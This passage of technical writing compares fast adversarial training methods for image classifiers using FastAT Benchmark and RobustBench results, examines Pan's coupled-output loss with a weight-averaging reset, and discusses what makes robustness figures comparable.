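Leaderboard entries differ in architecture, data and training schedule, so they are a poor guide to which training method works best. Pan and Yao built FastAT Benchmark to hold these constant. They reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs at 8/255, without extra data and with three random seeds. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a ResNet-18:

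| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 | 1.4 GB |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 | 1.4 GB |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 | 2.0 GB |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% | 49 | 2.5 GB |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 | 1.4 GB |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 | 1.9 GB |
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 | 1.3 GB |
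| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 | 1.4 GB |

LIET is a one-step method that removes information about the correct label from training. NuAT penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

Whether one-step methods beat PGD training depends on which PGD run is the reference. Pan and Yao state that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, and most of the ones in the table do beat the plain PGD run. But the one-step runs all use weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses those averaged weights for testing. Adding weight averaging to PGD training raises robust accuracy by 6.2 points with almost no extra computation, so the averaged PGD run is the fairer reference. No one-step method in the benchmark beats it on CIFAR-10, although LIET and NuAT come within half a point in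 less than half the time.

Neither linearity penalty does as well as averaged PGD. GradAlign is 2.5 points less robust than averaged PGD and takes 80% as long to train. N-FGSM, which has no penalty, is nearly as robust as GradAlign and trains in a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, GradAlign takes 26% longer than PGD training but is 1.9 points less robust.

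ELLE's average is low, but its runs differed widely. The standard deviation under AutoAttack is 25.3 points across three runs, which fits two networks near 47% and one near 3%. The same arithmetic suggests that the failed network had about 37% accuracy under 50-step PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the loss in robustness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw no collapse with ELLE even after 200 epochs, so the penalty's reliability seems to depend on the training settings.

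### Coupled outputs and a reset to the average

Pan's own method comes closer to multi-step training than GradAlign or ELLE does. It uses a loss that ties a network's outputs on attacked images to its outputs on clean ones, and a safeguard that undoes a collapse.

The attack moves each pixel value at random by half the budget up or down, takes one FGSM step of the full budget and clips the result. Let $z_c$ and $z_a$ be the logits for a clean image and its attacked copy, and let $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ be matrices holding these logits for a batch of $B$ images. The loss is

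$$\ell(x) + \frac{\kappa}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + \mu\,\|z_c - z_a\|^2 .$$

Pan computes the classification loss $\ell(x)$ on clean images only, with label smoothing. The last term penalizes each image's change in logits. The middle term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, computed over the whole batch. Pan says it discourages changes that concentrate in a few directions. This seems doubtful, because for a given total squared change, the nuclear norm is smallest when all the change lies in one direction. The weights $\kappa$ and $\mu$ rise linearly during training.

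These terms limit how much the outputs change but do not limit the curvature of the loss surface. The earlier function $a + 0.2b - c\,ab$ shows the difference if it represents the change in a logit. At the FGSM corner, the penalty is proportional to $(1.2 - c)^2$. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the slopes, which makes the network more robust, or by raising $c$ to 1.2, which removes the change at that corner but lets the logit change by 2.0 at $(1,-1)$. Collapse can therefore still happen with the coupling, and without the safeguard two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs did collapse.

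The safeguard relies on the running average of the weights, which usually stays robust for some time after the current weights fail. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the program replaces the weights with their running average. It resets the weights at most five times, at least three epochs apart.

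Pan chose the threshold from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. Resetting the same seed at a fixed epoch gave 50.0%, so the recovery comes from the reset itself. Resetting cannot prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts towards collapse too.

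The method's accuracies under AutoAttack, next to those from the benchmark, are:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

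Pan's method matches the robustness of multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and exceeds it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 points on Tiny-ImageNet. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD. The method is slower than most one-step methods because each update passes the images through the network three times. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 79.7%, 2.7 points below the averaged PGD run.

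The CIFAR-100 lead is 25 test images out of 10,000. It is larger than the variation between seeds, but Pan tuned the coupling weights for each dataset, while the PGD run used the benchmark's standard settings. The reset did not contribute to the lead, because it never triggered in the final CIFAR-100 runs. It also never triggered in the final Tiny-ImageNet runs, and it triggered for only one of the four CIFAR-10 seeds. Four runs without a collapse are limited evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

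Pan also checked whether different methods resist attacks on the same images. Across 16 healthy models, the rankings of 500 images by how well they survived AutoAttack had an average correlation of 0.82 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings). Pan's strongest network had a similar score of 0.85, but a collapsed one scored only 0.39. This suggests that the method produces ordinary robustness rather than exploiting a weakness in AutoAttack. The check is not very sensitive, though, since ranking the images by how hard their clean versions are gives 0.79.

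### The most robust models

The most robust CIFAR-10 models are well ahead of all of these. As of April 2026, the top RobustBench entry had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues produced it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It is an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 that used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. The best entries below it follow the same approach with less data or smaller networks:

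| Training | Architecture | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| "Robust Principles" | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| "Better Diffusion Models" | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

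The table omits MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Adding it to the top network raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%, the highest figure in Bunzel's survey for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But an adaptive attack, which replaced the operator with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients, lowered accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's 73.7%. The same thing happened with the two other leading networks the MeanSparse team added it to, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100.

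RobustBench's notes on the ten highest CIFAR-10 entries list synthetic data, ensembles and added operators, but no curvature or linearity penalty. The notes are brief, however, and do not give full training objectives. Smooth activations appear further down, in 26th place, where Dai and colleagues' network with a trainable activation has 61.6% robust accuracy. CURE, LLR and GradAlign appear only with networks trained on the original data, so the leaderboard does not show how well they would work at the scale of the top entries.

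The best CIFAR-100 entry is similar, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 42.67%, and RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 42.66%. The one-image difference comes from MALT, the attack that uses a linear approximation to choose its target classes.

More data and larger networks may not raise accuracy indefinitely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. We should not expect a classifier to recover the original label once an attack has changed what a person sees in the image.

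### What decides whether two models are comparable

Training conditions such as model size often affect robust accuracy more than the choice between good training methods. Three RobustBench networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* all used 100 million synthetic images. Their robust accuracy was 58.5% for a PreActResNet-18, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. The 7.6-point gap between the smallest and largest is about three times GradAlign's shortfall against averaged PGD in FastAT Benchmark.

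Extra data has an effect of similar size. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, a WideResNet-70-16 had 57.1% robust accuracy without extra images and 65.9% with them. The best RobustBench entry trained without extra or synthetic images has 58.1%, 15.6 points below the top entry. LLR is only 5.3 points below that entry, and part of this difference may come from improvements in training recipes since 2019.

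The dataset can change the methods' ranking as well as their scores. NuAT is within 0.4 points of averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 but 12.5 points behind on CIFAR-100. LIET is slightly behind PGD on both CIFAR datasets but slightly ahead on Tiny-ImageNet.

FastAT Benchmark reports results only for a budget of 8/255, and one-step methods may not match multi-step ones at larger budgets. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' experiments, the gap between N-FGSM with ELLE-A and ten-step PGD grew from 1.9 points at 8/255 to 4.3 at 16/255. Claims of comparable robustness should therefore include the budget.

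Even among models that have not collapsed, the strength of the attack can change which one ranks as more robust. On CIFAR-10, LIET is 1.8 points more robust than averaged PGD training under 50-step PGD, but 0.5 points less robust under the stronger AutoAttack.

Averaged PGD is not the strongest multi-step baseline either. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 with 52.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, trained with better data augmentation and no extra images. Yu and colleagues reached 54.8% with the same type of network by also tuning its activation. Pan's 50.45% matches the benchmark's multi-step reference but is below the best adversarial training results for a network of that size.

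Training times also leave out tuning, which takes considerable time for Pan's method. Its nuclear-norm weight of 4.0 works on CIFAR-10 but gives 11.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 results list 32 runs, including the four final ones. At about an hour each, these took as long as roughly 17 PGD runs. Someone who trains many models on similar data can recover that time, but for a single model on a new dataset, multi-step training may well take less time overall.
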